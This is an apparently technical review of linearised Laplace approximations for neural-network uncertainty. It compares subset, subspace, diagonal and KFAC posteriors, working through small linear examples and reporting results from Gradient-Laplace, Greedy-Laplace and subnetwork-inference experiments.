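In regression, every version of linearised Laplace centres its prediction on the trained network's output, so a shortcut can only get the width of the error bars wrong. Measuring that error requires a network small enough to compute the full posterior, but for some shortcuts its direction can be derived algebraically for every input. With the same prior precision, using a subset of weights or a subspace never gives wider error bars than the full posterior, and a low-rank update never gives narrower ones. Diagonal and layer-wise approximations can make the error bars too wide or too narrow.

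### An identity that fixes the direction

Let $g$ be the gradient of one output at a new input, written as a column. The full posterior's predictive variance $g^\top P^{-1}g$ is also the solution of a maximisation problem:

$$g^\top P^{-1}g=\max_v\big(2g^\top v-v^\top Pv\big).$$

Completing the square proves it, because

$$2g^\top v-v^\top Pv=g^\top P^{-1}g-(v-P^{-1}g)^\top P\,(v-P^{-1}g).$$

The last term is never negative, and it vanishes at $v=P^{-1}g$.

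Suppose a shortcut allows uncertainty only along the columns of a matrix $V$. Limiting the search to vectors $v=V\mu$ gives a maximum of

$$g^\top V(V^\top PV)^{-1}V^\top g,$$

which is exactly the subspace posterior's predictive variance. A maximum over fewer candidates cannot be larger, so this variance never exceeds the full posterior's, at familiar or unfamiliar inputs. Adding a column to $V$ never lowers it. The two variances are equal when $P^{-1}g$ happens to lie in the subspace.

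The argument covers subsets of weights, last-layer Laplace, ELLA and the samples of Miani and colleagues that leave the training predictions unchanged. It doesn't depend on the loss, so it also holds for classification. With several outputs, $g$ can be the gradient of any combination of logits, such as the difference between two classes.

Other shortcuts keep the prior in every direction but drop part of the curvature, replacing $P$ with $P-R$, where $R$ is the dropped part. If $R$ has no negative eigenvalues, the maximisation subtracts no more than before for every $v$, so the variance cannot fall. This holds for a low-rank update built from exact eigenvectors. It also holds for leaving out some training examples, unless the remaining ones are scaled up to represent the full dataset, which removes the guarantee. Dropping all the curvature gives the prior variance, the largest possible.

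### Two weights and seven covariances

The linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ makes these errors easy to check, because its gradient at an input is the input itself. Four training examples at $(1,1)$, with noise variance 1 and prior precision 1, give

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{-1}=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data determine the sum of the weights fairly well but do not constrain their difference. The table gives the predictive variance at three inputs.

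| Covariance | $g=(1,1)$ | $g=(1,-1)$ | $g=(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.222 | 2 | 0.556 |
| Diagonal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only $w_1$ uncertain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the leading direction $(1,1)$ uncertain | 0.222 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Only the direction $(1,-1)$ uncertain | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Leading direction as a low-rank update | 0.222 | 2 | 0.556 |
| Prior alone | 2 | 2 | 1 |

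The diagonal approximation gives error bars that are too wide at $(1,1)$ and too narrow at $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. It leaves out the negative correlation between the weights, which makes their deviations cancel at $(1,1)$ and reinforce each other at $(1,-1)$. At $(1,0)$ only $w_1$ affects the prediction. Its variance is 0.556 when $w_2$ is free to vary, but the diagonal approximation uses $1/5$, its variance when $w_2$ is known.

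Treating only $w_1$ as uncertain gives a variance of 0.2 at all three inputs, because $w_1$ affects the output equally at each one. That is close to correct at $(1,1)$ but only a tenth of the correct variance at $(1,-1)$.

As with 100 examples, keeping only the leading direction misses all the variance at $(1,-1)$, keeping only the direction $(1,-1)$ misses all of it at $(1,1)$, and the low-rank update is exact. The prior alone gives the correct variance only at $(1,-1)$, because the data reduce the uncertainty at the other two inputs.

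KFAC's effect on the error bars depends on which layers the weights are in. In this model, KFAC reproduces the full posterior because the weights share a layer with one output and every training example has the same activations. If two weights with the same precision matrix were in different layers, KFAC would drop the off-diagonal entries of 4 and give the same variances as the diagonal approximation, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

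Dropping curvature is guaranteed not to narrow the error bars only if the dropped part has no negative eigenvalues. If we keep the data's curvature for $w_1$ and leave $w_2$ at its prior, the precision matrix is diagonal, with entries 5 and 1, and the variance is 1.2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. This is too large at $(1,1)$ and too small at $(1,-1)$, even though we only deleted entries from the data's contribution.

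### From a variance to a probability

In a two-class problem, a narrower error bar means a more confident prediction. Suppose the network's logit is 3 at an input where the variance is 2 under the full posterior and 0.2 under a subset posterior, as at $(1,-1)$ in the table. The probit approximation gives these probabilities.

| Variance of the logit | Scaled logit | Probability | NLL if the prediction is wrong |
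|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAP estimate) | 3.00 | 0.953 | 3.05 |
| 0.2 (subset) | 2.89 | 0.947 | 2.94 |
| 2 (full posterior) | 2.25 | 0.904 | 2.35 |

The full posterior raises the estimated chance of a mistake from 4.7 to 9.6 per cent, but the subset raises it only to 5.3 per cent. A subset's variance lies between zero and the full posterior's, so its estimate of that chance always lies between the MAP network's and the full posterior's. A badly chosen subset therefore leaves the MAP network's overconfidence in place but cannot increase it.

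### How far the diagonal and the layer blocks can miss

The diagonal approximation can overestimate the full posterior's variance by at most a factor of $D$, the number of weights, but there is no such limit on how far it can underestimate it. The upper limit follows from the identity, because $D$ times the diagonal of any precision matrix, minus the matrix itself, has no negative eigenvalues. If the shortcut keeps the exact block of each of $L$ layers, the same argument limits the overestimate to a factor of $L$, however many weights each layer has. In the two-weight example the limit is 2, and the actual factor at $(1,1)$ is 1.8.

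The diagonal's underestimate has no such limit. With $n$ training examples at $(1,1)$ instead of four, the full posterior's variance at $(1,-1)$ stays at 2, while the diagonal's falls to $2/(n+1)$, so the underestimate gets worse with more data.

On average over the training inputs, the diagonal always errs upwards or not at all. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the full posterior's average variance over the $N$ training inputs is

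$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of the GGN. The diagonal's average has the same form, with the GGN's diagonal entries in place of its eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and the function $s/(s+\lambda)$ flattens as $s$ grows, so averaging first can only raise the sum. In the example the eigenvalues are 8 and 0 and the diagonal entries are 4 and 4. The averages are 0.222 and 0.4, as in the table's first column. Exact layer blocks have the same property.

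The diagonal approximation therefore gives error bars that are too wide near the training data and can be far too narrow elsewhere, which makes them unhelpful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the example, it gives the training input $(1,1)$ and the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$ the same variance, although their variances under the full posterior differ by a factor of nine.

KFAC also introduces errors within each layer. When examples with large activations have small gradient factors, as in many classifiers' last layers, it overstates the precision and makes the error bars too narrow. When examples with large activations have large gradient factors, it understates the precision and makes the error bars too wide. For example, if a layer has one weight and the activation and gradient factors are 4 and 1 for one example and 1 and 0.1 for another, the true precision from the data is 4.1, but KFAC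 gives 2.75. The factored prior of Ritter and colleagues can only narrow the error bars.

### The average over familiar inputs

Raha and colleagues proved a version of the subset result for the average over inputs. They define an idealised predictive variance for a subset $S$ of the weights,

$$\mathrm{IPV}(S)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\bar g_S(x)^\top\Big(\Lambda_S+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{N}I\Big)^{-1}\bar g_S(x)\Big].$$

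Here $\bar g_S$ is the gradient with respect to the weights in $S$, taken at the weights that training would approach with unlimited data, and $\Lambda_S$ is the average of $\bar g_S\bar g_S^\top$ over the distribution that produced the training inputs. By their Theorem 1, $\mathrm{IPV}(S)\le\mathrm{IPV}(S')$ whenever $S$ is contained in $S'$. A subset therefore never overestimates the full posterior's average variance, and adding weights to it never increases the shortfall.

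The identity gives the same ordering at each input separately, including inputs far from the training data, so averaging it proves the theorem. It also applies directly to the trained network, without the further assumptions that Raha and colleagues need to connect their idealised quantity to the real one. One of these is that $\sqrt{k^3\log p/N}$ tends to zero, where $k$ is the number of selected weights, $p$ the total number of weights and $N$ the number of training examples. In their experiment on predicting a song's release year, with 98,801 weights and 463,715 training examples, this quantity is about 1.8 for 50 selected weights and 14 for 201.

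Their proof also produces a useful formula for the average. An average of $\bar g_S^\top M\bar g_S$ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $M\Lambda_S$, so

$$\mathrm{IPV}(S)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\operatorname{Tr}\Big[\Big(\Lambda_S+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{N}I\Big)^{-1}\Lambda_S\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}.$$

The $s_j$ are now the eigenvalues of $N\Lambda_S/\sigma^2$, the GGN that $N$ typical examples would give for the subset. The sum is the effective number of parameters in the subset, to which each direction adds between nearly 0, if the data barely constrain it, and nearly 1, if they determine it well. With $k$ weights in the subset, the sum cannot exceed $k$, so the average variance is at most $k/N$ times the noise variance.

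This limit is very low when the subset is small and the dataset is large. The last layer of the release-year network has 201 weights, so its average variance is at most 0.00043 of the noise variance, and adding it to the noise widens the complete error bar by no more than 0.02 per cent. Using all 98,801 weights widens it by at most about 10 per cent. On familiar regression data, ordinary test likelihood is therefore nearly the same for a good small subset as for a bad one. The limit applies to an average over familiar inputs, and the variance at an unfamiliar input can be much larger.

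For two-class problems, Raha and colleagues divide the variance due to the weights by the variance of the label itself. To first order, this ratio is the logit's variance multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The subset ordering still holds, and the same trace calculation limits the average ratio to $k/N$. Confident inputs get very little weight in this average. At $p=0.999$ the weight is about 0.001, so the logit's variance could be about a thousand times $k/N$ before the ratio exceeded $k/N$.

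Direct measurements agree with the theory. For subsets of 50 to 10,000 weights in the release-year network, Raha and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the standard deviations of the subset and the full posterior. They fixed the prior precision at 1, so any difference means the subset's standard deviation was smaller. They also checked how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the prediction of a stronger reference network. When the subset consisted of the weights with the smallest diagonal precisions, the intervals contained too few of these predictions at every subset size.

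*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference* had already proved in 2025 that no subspace has a larger total variance over a set of inputs than the full posterior. A larger total is therefore closer to the correct one, so subspaces can be ranked by their totals even when the full posterior can't be computed. On networks small enough to check, this ranking rarely differed from a ranking by divergence from the full posterior. However, a subspace with a larger total can still be less accurate at a particular input. Over $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in the example, $w_1$ alone has a total of 0.4 and the leading direction has 0.222, but the leading direction gives the exact variance at $(1,1)$.

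In the same experiments, picking weights by the diagonal estimate narrowed the error bars as far as possible. The total variance was exactly zero on all four regression datasets at every subset size the researchers tried, so the error bars were the same as the MAP network's.

### Coverage that leaves out the noise

Low coverage can have causes other than a shortcut dropping too many directions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* tests a network with 2,701 weights on a noisy one-dimensional curve, using a subspace of 50 leading directions. Intervals of two standard deviations, nominally 95 per cent, contained about 75 per cent of the held-out points with 100 training examples and about 40 per cent with 1,000.

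The intervals appear to omit the noise in the held-out points, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. Intervals that included it would contain about 95 per cent of the points around any well-fitted curve. The $k/N$ limit gives a rough estimate of the coverage without it. With 50 directions and 1,000 examples, the average variance is at most 0.05 of the noise variance. At that limit, two standard deviations are 0.45 of the noise's standard deviation, which covers about 35 per cent of Gaussian noise. With 100 examples, the same calculation gives 84 per cent. Both estimates are close to the reported figures.

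The full posterior would also do poorly on this test. To reach 95 per cent coverage without the noise term, its average variance would have to match the noise variance, which requires as many effective parameters as training examples. The paper instead divides the data's curvature by $N$, which raises the limit on the average variance from $k/N$ to $k$ times the noise variance. Two to four directions were then enough to reach the target coverage in the regression tests. By the identity, this widens the error bars at every input if the prior stays the same, so uncertainty about the weights stands in for the noise that the intervals had left out.

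### Rescaling the subset's prior

The guarantee for subsets requires the same prior precision in the subset as in the full posterior. In subnetwork inference, Daxberger and colleagues instead use $\lambda_S=\lambda s/D$ for $s$ weights out of $D$. Their reason comes from the variance that the prior gives an output before any training data arrive,

$$\frac1\lambda\sum_{d=1}^{D}J_d(x)^2,$$

where $J_d$ is the derivative with respect to weight $d$. A subset keeps only $s$ of the $D$ terms, so they lower the prior precision in proportion to keep the sum at about the same size. This works well if the selected weights have typical derivatives.

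In the two-weight example, the rule halves the prior precision when only $w_1$ is uncertain. This lowers the subset's precision from 5 to 4.5 and raises its variance from 0.2 to 0.222. The new variance exactly matches the full posterior's at the input $(1,1)$, where the output has the same derivative with respect to both weights. At $(1,0.8)$, the full posterior's variance is 0.2, which the subset matches with the original prior but exceeds by 11 per cent with the rescaled one.

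The excess can be much larger. For the ResNet-18 subset, the rule divides the prior precision by 263, so a selected weight that the training data do not constrain has 263 times the variance it has under the full posterior. If the prediction at a new input depends only on that weight, its error bars are about 16 times too wide.

Rescaling can also lower the predictive variance as more weights are treated as uncertain, because each added weight raises the prior precision of all the others. At $(1,0.8)$, going from one uncertain weight to two lowers the variance from 0.222 to 0.2. Daxberger and colleagues claim about their tabular regression tests that including more weight variances "will thus only increase predictive uncertainty", which is true at a fixed prior precision but not always under rescaling.

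The rule also affects their one-dimensional regression test with two clusters of data. The prior precision was 3 for the full posterior and for the diagonal approximation, which also covers all the weights. It was 0.09 for the subset with 3 per cent of the weights and 0.03 for the subset with 1 per cent, so each weight in the smaller subset had a hundred times the prior variance it had in the full posterior. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of correlations, because the prior changed as well.

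For the last layer, Daxberger and colleagues calculated the full covariance matrix and kept only that layer's block. This differs from inverting that layer's own precision matrix, and the identity does not cover this case. In the two-weight example, keeping the full covariance's entry for $w_1$ gives 0.556 at all three inputs, which is too wide at $(1,1)$, too narrow at $(1,-1)$ and exact at $(1,0)$.

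## Which weights or directions to keep

At the same prior precision, a posterior over a subset of the weights never gives a larger predictive variance than the full posterior, so the best subset of a given size is the one that loses the least variance. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues kept the weights with the largest posterior variances, whereas in 2026 Raha and colleagues proposed keeping those with the largest average squared gradients, a rule they call Gradient-Laplace. With the diagonal approximation to the variances, the two rules rank the weights in exactly opposite orders.

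### Opposite rankings from the same numbers

For a regression network with one output, the diagonal approximation gives weight $d$ the variance $1/P_{dd}$, where

$$P_{dd}=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^NJ_d(x_n)^2+\lambda .$$

The variance rule picks the weights with the smallest $P_{dd}$, and Gradient-Laplace picks those with the largest. A weight's variance depends on how tightly the data constrain it, but the error bar also depends on how much the weight affects the output. If the weights are uncorrelated, weight $d$ adds $J_d(x_*)^2/P_{dd}$ to the predictive variance, so even a very uncertain weight adds nothing when its gradient is zero.

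A dead ReLU unit, the extreme case, outputs zero for every training input, so the weights into and out of it have zero gradients on the training data. The data add nothing to the precision of these weights, which keep the prior variance $1/\lambda$, the largest any weight can have. Daxberger and colleagues found that ranking ResNet-18's weights by diagonal Laplace variance selected these weights, so they switched to SWAG, which disregards weights with zero training gradients.

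In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, 93 per cent of the 17,922 weights in the network for one regression dataset, ENB, had gradients of almost zero. A subset chosen by largest diagonal variance would include about 16,700 of these weights before any others.

Choosing the weights with large gradients on the training data is not always a reliable way to decide which to keep, either. An example is the linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$ with noise variance and prior precision both 1, and 100 training examples, half at $(1,0.1,0)$ and half at $(1,-0.1,0)$. The third weight has no effect on the training outputs because $x_3$ is always zero. The table shows the results when only one weight is treated as uncertain.

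| Uncertain weight | Posterior variance | Average squared gradient | Predictive variance at $(1,0.1,0)$ | Predictive variance at $(1,2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| $w_2$ | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |
| $w_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | – | – | 0.0149 | 2.01 |

The variance rule selects $w_3$, which gives no error bars. Gradient-Laplace selects $w_1$, the best choice for familiar inputs, but this misses nearly all the variance at the unfamiliar input $(1,2,0)$. The best choice there is $w_2$, because the training data constrain it weakly and the prediction at that input depends on it heavily.

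Gradient-Laplace can handle this case if the user has examples of the unfamiliar inputs when choosing the subset. It averages the squared gradients over a reference dataset, which can be the training data or a separate evaluation set. With $(1,2,0)$ as the reference, the averages are 1, 4 and 0, so the rule picks $w_2$. Using the training data adds almost no computation, while an evaluation set requires extra backward passes.

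### When the largest gradients are the best choice

Raha and colleagues proved two theorems comparing the rules. The measure in both is how far a subset's predictive variance, averaged over inputs from the same distribution as the training data, falls short of the full posterior's. Both theorems depend on the matrix $\Lambda$, the average of $\bar g\bar g^\top$ over those inputs, where $\bar g$ is the gradient with respect to all the weights.

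Theorem 2 assumes that every weight has the same prior variance and that

$$\Lambda=\operatorname{diag}(t)+C,$$

where all entries of $t$ are positive and $C$ is a positive semi-definite matrix that stays the same when the weights are reordered. Such a $C$ has one value everywhere on its diagonal and one value everywhere off it, so no pair of weights is more closely related than any other. As the number of training examples grows, the probability that Gradient-Laplace picks the best possible subset of $k$ weights tends to one. So does the probability that the variance rule, using diagonal Laplace estimates, picks the worst.

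For a subset $S$ of size $k$, the average variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\operatorname{Tr}\Big[\Big(I+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{N}\big(\operatorname{diag}(t_S)+C_k\big)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\Big],$$

where $C_k$ is the same block of $C$ whichever weights one chooses. Subsets therefore differ only in $t_S$, and raising any entry of $t_S$ raises the trace. The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$, which are the average squared gradients, equal the entries of $t$ plus a constant, so the weights with the largest gradients give the highest average and those with the smallest give the lowest.

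The remaining conditions ensure that the correct ranking can be recovered from the training data. The gradients must have light tails, the subset must be small relative to the dataset, and the $k$-th largest entry of $t$ must exceed any smaller entry by at least $\sqrt{\log p/N}$, where $p$ is the number of weights. The song-year experiment failed to meet the condition on subset size even with 50 weights.

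Theorem 3 allows unequal correlations but requires them to be small. For some $\epsilon$ below 1, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of $\Lambda$ must sum to less than $\epsilon$ times the diagonal entry. If the $k$-th largest diagonal entry is also more than $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ times the $k$-th smallest, Gradient-Laplace does at least as well as the variance rule, with probability tending to one. If the $k$-th largest exceeds the next largest by the same factor, Gradient-Laplace does at least as well as every subset that shares no weights with the top $k$. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the factor is 3, which is a large gap between neighbouring entries in a list of thousands.

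Neither condition on $\Lambda$ can hold exactly in a ReLU network, because both theorems require all its eigenvalues to be positive. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its bias, and halving those out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Some linear combination of the gradients is therefore zero at every input, which gives $\Lambda$ a zero eigenvalue. The theorems describe an idealised case in which the gradient rule is right, and the evidence for real networks comes from the experiments.

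### Greedy-Laplace: skipping redundant weights

The gradient rule can spend its whole budget on weights that do the same job. Suppose a linear model with three weights has 100 training examples, half at $(2,2,1)$ and half at $(2,2,-1)$, with noise variance and prior precision 1. The precision matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}401&400&0\\400&401&0\\0&0&101\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient-Laplace with $k=2$ keeps $w_1$ and $w_2$, which affect the output identically. This subset has 1.00 effective parameters, compared with 1.99 for the full posterior. Keeping $w_1$ and $w_3$ instead also gives 1.99.

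Greedy-Laplace, the second method of Raha and colleagues, takes these correlations into account:

1. Rank the weights by average squared gradient and take the top $2k$ as candidates.
2. Compute the precision matrix of the candidates, including their correlations.
3. Select the candidate $s$ with the largest diagonal entry.
4. Delete its row and column, and correct the rest of the matrix:
$$P_{\text{new}}=P_{-s,-s}-\frac{P_{-s,s}\,P_{s,-s}}{P_{s,s}},$$
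where $-s$ means all the remaining candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $k$ weights have been selected.

In the example, the first pass selects $w_1$. The correction lowers the entry for $w_2$ from 401 to $401-400^2/401\approx2$ and leaves the entry for $w_3$ at 101, so the second pass selects $w_3$. A weight's corrected entry is its precision when the selected weights are free to vary. It is low for $w_2$ because $w_1$ can compensate for any change in $w_2$.

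At each selection, the procedure makes the determinant of the selected block as large as possible, which favours weights that the data determine well and that do not duplicate one another. Raha and colleagues say it aims to retain the weights with the greatest variability, but a large diagonal entry in a precision matrix means a small variance. The refinement can only choose among its candidates, so it fails if the top $2k$ weights are all near-copies. In the experiments, Raha and colleagues widened the pool to $2k+1{,}000$, with a cap of 30,000.

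### Tests against the full posterior

In the song-year tests of Raha and colleagues, averaged over ten training runs, both gradient-based methods came much closer to the full posterior's standard deviation as the subsets grew. The variance rule and "Last k", which keeps the final $k$ weights in layer order, improved much less. The gradient-based subsets matched or beat the last layer at comparable sizes, and at the larger sizes the coverage of their intervals approached that of an ensemble.

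The researchers also divided the ten CIFAR-10 image classes into two groups of five and trained residual networks to tell the groups apart. Greedy-Laplace and Gradient-Laplace came almost equally close to the full posterior on ResNet-20, which has 272,000 weights. Greedy-Laplace's advantage grew with network size, and on the largest network, ResNet-110 with 1.73 million weights, it was clearest for larger subsets. On the three smaller networks, both methods were roughly ten times closer to the full posterior than the variance rule and Last k. The ranking was the same in a ten-class version.

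The third set of tests used four small tabular datasets (Boston, concrete, energy and wine), each with two network sizes and 50 repetitions. These tests also included KFAC over all layers, which came closer to the full posterior than the diagonal-based methods did. The gradient-based subsets matched or surpassed KFAC at moderate sizes. This is evidence that keeping a few well-chosen weights with all their correlations can approximate the full posterior better than keeping every weight with simplified correlations.

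The CIFAR-10 results probably overstate how well the gradient rule works. To make the full posterior computable, the researchers built its curvature from 2,000 of the 50,000 training images, and they fixed the prior precision at 1 throughout. If the data added no curvature, $P$ would be $\lambda I$ and a subset's predictive variance would be $\sum_{d\in S}J_d(x_*)^2/\lambda$. Choosing the weights with the largest squared gradients maximises that sum. In the two-class test, 2,000 images can add curvature in at most 2,000 of ResNet-110's 1.73 million directions, so the test is much closer to the no-curvature case than a test with all the training images would be.

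Raha and colleagues also tested diagonal Laplace variances on ResNets, although Daxberger and colleagues had already rejected these for ResNet-18 and used SWAG variances instead. The tests did not include SWAG. They mostly measure fidelity, with coverage as a secondary check, and report no test likelihoods. The tests therefore show that diagonal Laplace variances are a poor way to choose weights, but not that the 2021 method is inferior.

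### Exploration in the Wheel Bandit

The Wheel Bandit, which Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also used, tests whether the error bars lead to good decisions. In each of 16,000 rounds, the program receives a random point on a disk and picks an action. The central action always gives a reward of about 1. If the point lies in a thin ring at the edge, one of the four outer actions gives about 50, and the quadrant determines which one. The program draws a possible reward for each action from its predictive distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so wider error bars lead to more exploration.

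Raha and colleagues used a network with 11,001 weights and averaged over 25 runs. The table gives the total regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. With the narrower ring, always choosing the central action would give a regret of about 76,000.

| Uncertain weights | Ring 9.75% of disk, 100 weights | Ring 9.75% of disk, 500 weights | Ring 19% of disk, 100 weights | Ring 19% of disk, 500 weights |
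|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-Laplace | 38,177 | 8,212 | 20,748 | 7,655 |
| Greedy-Laplace | 21,569 | 8,617 | 27,527 | 7,732 |
| Largest diagonal Laplace variance | 47,185 | 33,796 | 60,640 | 48,953 |
| Last k | 35,340 | 30,556 | 38,474 | 32,132 |
| Last layer (101 weights) | 30,266 | 30,266 | 26,746 | 26,746 |
| None (MAP estimate) | 43,299 | 43,299 | 50,082 | 50,082 |

With 500 weights, both gradient-based methods did far better than the others and were much more consistent. At the narrower ring, the standard error was 355 for Gradient-Laplace and over 7,000 for the variance rule. The larger spread could mean that the variance rule led to the big reward in some runs and missed it in others.

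With 100 weights, the advantage disappears. At the narrower ring, Gradient-Laplace did worse on average than the last layer and Last k, though the standard errors of around 7,000 are too large to separate them. Greedy-Laplace had the lowest average there, but its lead over the last layer is about one standard error of the difference. At the wider ring, Greedy-Laplace did worse than Gradient-Laplace. The reliable result is that using 500 weights with large gradients gives good exploration. How such a subset compares with the last layer at equal size is unresolved.

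The prior precision was 1 for every subset, so the smaller subsets gave narrower error bars and less exploration. The rescaling that Daxberger and colleagues recommend would have lowered it to about 0.009 for a subset of 100 of the 11,001 weights. That would have changed the amount of exploration for every method in the table, and possibly how the methods ranked.

### The best directions for a given set of inputs

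The same choice arises for directions that combine many weights, and here it has an exact solution. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* starts from a set $X$ of $n$ inputs and the full posterior's covariance of all their outputs,

$$\Sigma_X=J_XP^{-1}J_X^\top=UEU^\top .$$

Here $J_X$ stacks the Jacobians of the inputs, the columns of $U$ are eigenvectors, and $E$ is diagonal with the eigenvalues in decreasing order. The aim is to find $s$ directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, whose subspace posterior gives the covariance closest to $\Sigma_X$, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

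No matrix of rank $s$ can be closer to $\Sigma_X$ than $U_sE_sU_s^\top$, which keeps the $s$ largest eigenvalues. The theorem says that a subspace posterior can reach this limit, with

$$V^*=P^{-1}J_X^\top U_s .$$

We can check this by multiplying out, which gives $J_XV^*=\Sigma_XU_s=U_sE_s$ and $V^{*\top}PV^*=U_s^\top\Sigma_XU_s=E_s$. The subspace posterior's covariance is therefore $U_sE_s\,E_s^{-1}\,E_sU_s^\top=U_sE_sU_s^\top$. If the $s$-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, the optimal subspace is unique.

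The best directions depend on which inputs $X$ contains. In the two-weight linear model with four training examples at $(1,1)$, the best single direction is $(1,1)$, the one with the most curvature, if $X$ contains only that input. If $X$ also contains the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$, the best direction becomes $(1,-1)$, because the variance is 2 at that input and 0.222 at the training input. The data do not constrain this direction at all.

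In regression with $X$ equal to the whole training set, the best subspace consists of the leading eigenvectors of the GGN. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $s_j$ adds $\sigma^2s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$ to the total variance over the training inputs, which increases with $s_j$. Keeping the steep directions therefore works well for inputs similar to the training data, but flat directions can matter more for unfamiliar inputs, as with single weights.

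The formula needs $P^{-1}$, which one cannot compute. The practical version replaces it with a KFAC or diagonal approximation and uses a random sample of training inputs for $X$, such as 100 images. It then computes $V^\top PV$ for the chosen directions from the exact GGN, which takes one pass over the data. The crude approximation therefore affects only the choice of directions, just as it affects only the choice of weights in subnetwork inference.

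The researchers compared each method with the full posterior on networks with 12,000 to 19,000 weights. The optimal directions, which they computed from the test inputs, came close to the full posterior even when there were fewer of them than 1% of the number of weights. This result is an upper limit for other methods. Among the practical methods, directions were generally closer than subsets of weights, except on ENB, where the network had many dead weights and some subsets did slightly better. Directions built from the diagonal approximation always beat weights ranked by the same approximation, so that gain comes from how the method uses the approximation.

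The next table shows test NLL for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. All methods used the same prior precision.

| What is uncertain | Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 kept | CIFAR-10, 1,000 kept | Ten ImageNet classes, 100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MAP estimate) | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| Weights with largest diagonal Laplace variance | 0.286 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
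| Weights with largest SWAG variance | 0.283 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| Weights of largest magnitude | 0.283 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| Directions from the diagonal approximation | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.271 |
| Directions from KFAC | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.277 |

SWAG did better than the diagonal estimate on CIFAR-10, which supports the switch that Daxberger and colleagues made. But picking the largest weights did equally well, although Daxberger and colleagues had argued that their rule differs in principle from magnitude-based selection. This paper does not test Gradient-Laplace, and the one by Raha and colleagues does not compare it with SWAG selection.

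The KFAC directions were best on the first two datasets, and 120 of them on CIFAR-10 (0.263) did better than 1,000 weights chosen by any rule. On the ImageNet classes, the differences in NLL are smaller than the spread between runs. Increasing the number of KFAC directions there from 10 to 100 worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.036 to 0.048, compared with 0.040 for the MAP network.

Directions also take much more memory than weights, because each one is as large as the network. For the ResNet-9, which has 668,234 weights, 120 directions take about 320 megabytes, enough to hold the covariance matrix for nearly 9,000 weights. Comparing equal numbers of directions and weights therefore favours directions, and a subset of weights that used the same memory might close some of the gap.

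### How the scaling of the data changes the number of directions

The number of directions needed also depends on how heavily the posterior weights the data. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* keeps the $d$ leading eigenvectors of the GGN and holds the rest of the weight space fixed. It increases $d$ step by step, re-estimating the prior variance each time, until the predictive intervals contain a target share of held-out points.

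On a noisy curve with 50 training points, the ordinary posterior needed 31 directions for 90 per cent coverage. Dividing the data's curvature by $N$, which treats the whole training set as one average example, reduced this to 2. With 1,000 points, the ordinary posterior needed 43 directions and the rescaled one still needed 2.

The rescaled posterior is much wider along the steep directions. With 1,000 examples, a curvature of 10 per example and prior precision 1, the variance along a direction is $1/10{,}001$ under the ordinary posterior and $1/11$ under the rescaled one. The ordinary posterior therefore gets little width from its leading directions and needs flatter ones as well, whose variance is close to the prior's. The counts of 2 and 31 directions come from different posteriors, so they do not show that two directions capture most of the ordinary one. The coverage target also exaggerates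 the difference, because the intervals leave out the noise.

These results used sampled weights in the original network, where the flat directions made the mean prediction clearly worse at 1,000 points. Linearising the network restored the mean, but the ordinary posterior then missed its coverage target even at the limit of 50 directions. On the concrete dataset, with a network of about a million weights, the rescaled posterior reached its target with 3 or 4 directions, while the ordinary one covered about 60 per cent with 50.

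The extra width made results worse in a third test, on a recurrent network with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. With fixed weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. Sampling weights from the ordinary posterior over three directions gave 8,732 valid strings. The rescaled posterior gave only 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, and the longer strings included chemically implausible molecules. The researchers treated this as a sensitivity test, since the original network was already reasonably well calibrated.

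They also measured which individual weights the leading directions involve, using the activity score

$$\nu_i=\sum_{j=1}^d\lambda_j\,p_{j,i}^2,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the $j$-th eigenvalue and $p_{j,i}$ is the entry of its eigenvector for weight $i$. If the sum ran over all the eigenvectors, the score would be the weight's diagonal entry in the GGN, which in regression is proportional to the average squared gradient that Gradient-Laplace uses. On the concrete network, 0.1 per cent of the weights accounted for about 95 per cent of the total score. On the molecular network, it took 7.6 per cent. A small subset chosen by gradient can therefore contain most of the steepest directions, but the score gives almost no weight to the flat directions that can dominate the variance at unfamiliar inputs.

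## Which shortcut predicts best on the same networks

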